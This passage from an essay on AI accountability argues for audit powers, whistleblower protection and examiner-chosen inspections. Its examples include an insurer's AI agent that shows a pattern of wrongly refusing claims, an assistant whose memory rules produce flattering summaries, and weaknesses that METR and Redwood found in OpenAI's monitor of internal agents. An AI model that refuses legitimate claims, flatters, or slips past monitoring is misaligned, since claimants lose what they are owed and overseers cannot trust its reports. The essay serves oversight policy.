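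The law should therefore punish the insurer for leaving out what its staff knew or what its saved records plainly showed. It should also require the insurer to correct an answer once it learns more, so that the insurer gains nothing from a hasty first reply. The size of the penalty matters too. A fine of $2.1 million would hardly worry a large insurer, but having to withdraw the agent until the answer was complete would cost it money every day.

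The Volkswagen employee who spoke to California's officials shows why whistleblowers need protection, but whistleblowers can reveal only what somebody has noticed. Several Volkswagen engineers knew about the software because they had written it. At the insurer, claims staff are the most likely to notice a strange pattern of refusals. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers, but not an insurer's claims handlers. Protection should therefore extend to employees of firms that adapt a model and of firms that retrain it for them.

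There may be no whistleblower for the woman's assistant, because the developer's staff wrote the rules for its memory but probably none of them has read her notes. An employee could warn that the rules tend to produce flattering summaries, but could not reveal what happened to her. Such a warning would still be a good reason to test more assistants.

The remaining remedy is to let the examiner choose what to examine. Anthropic could drop METR's check of computing power because METR had no right to insist on it. The insurance supervisor should pick the weeks, versions and claims itself, preferably after the insurer has sent it hashes of all the saved versions, so that it would notice if one went missing. It should also publish how many requests the company refused and why. METR's table of redacted evidence is a useful example, because it lets readers see which conclusions have the weakest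 public support.

An examiner also needs enough time to make use of a free choice. The equivalent of two and a half people spent eleven weeks on one question at one developer. A supervisor responsible for a hundred insurers could not repeat that at each of them. It would have to start with the invented claims and reserve longer visits for firms with odd results.

### What does cooperation bring?

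All these remedies assume that the company would prefer to hide something. Many companies want their systems to work, and one that helps willingly can tell an examiner things that no legal demand would produce. One researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that AI had let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. METR could not have learned this from test scores, and the answers gave it two competing explanations to examine.

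Regulators need to check answers a company gives willingly as much as those it gives reluctantly. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated a factor of 2 for the company's overall rate of improvement.

Cooperation is also quicker. METR published its findings twelve weeks after it arrived, while the Commission was still assessing written replies in December about incidents the companies had disclosed in the summer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commission, which must be ready to defend its case in court, whereas METR only had to persuade its readers. But the insurer's agent would have gone through twelve versions even in those twelve weeks, so an examiner who wants to correct a fault while it still matters has good reason to talk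 to the engineers first.

With OpenAI's cooperation, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks inside the company and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes, and nobody outside the company can yet confirm them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this kind of access as a way to be accountable without publishing everything. Evaluators see material that could help criminals or competitors, and the public receives their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is sensible if evaluators can publish enough to support their conclusions, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from doing so.

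Legal powers could make companies less open. An engineer who knows that an answer might lead to a fine will want a lawyer to read it first, and the lawyer will probably remove detail. But Volkswagen's experience suggests that a company with something to hide will cooperate when withholding an explanation would harm it more than giving one. An insurance supervisor could start with an informal conversation about the rise in refusals, and use its powers only if the insurer declined a request or gave answers that its records contradicted. The insurer would still have to save every version of its AI system from the start.

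Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the company and read the unredacted report. That would let elected officials check METR's conclusion without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors. A subpoena might also make other developers more reluctant to allow outside investigations, which is a reason to legally require all developers to give such access.
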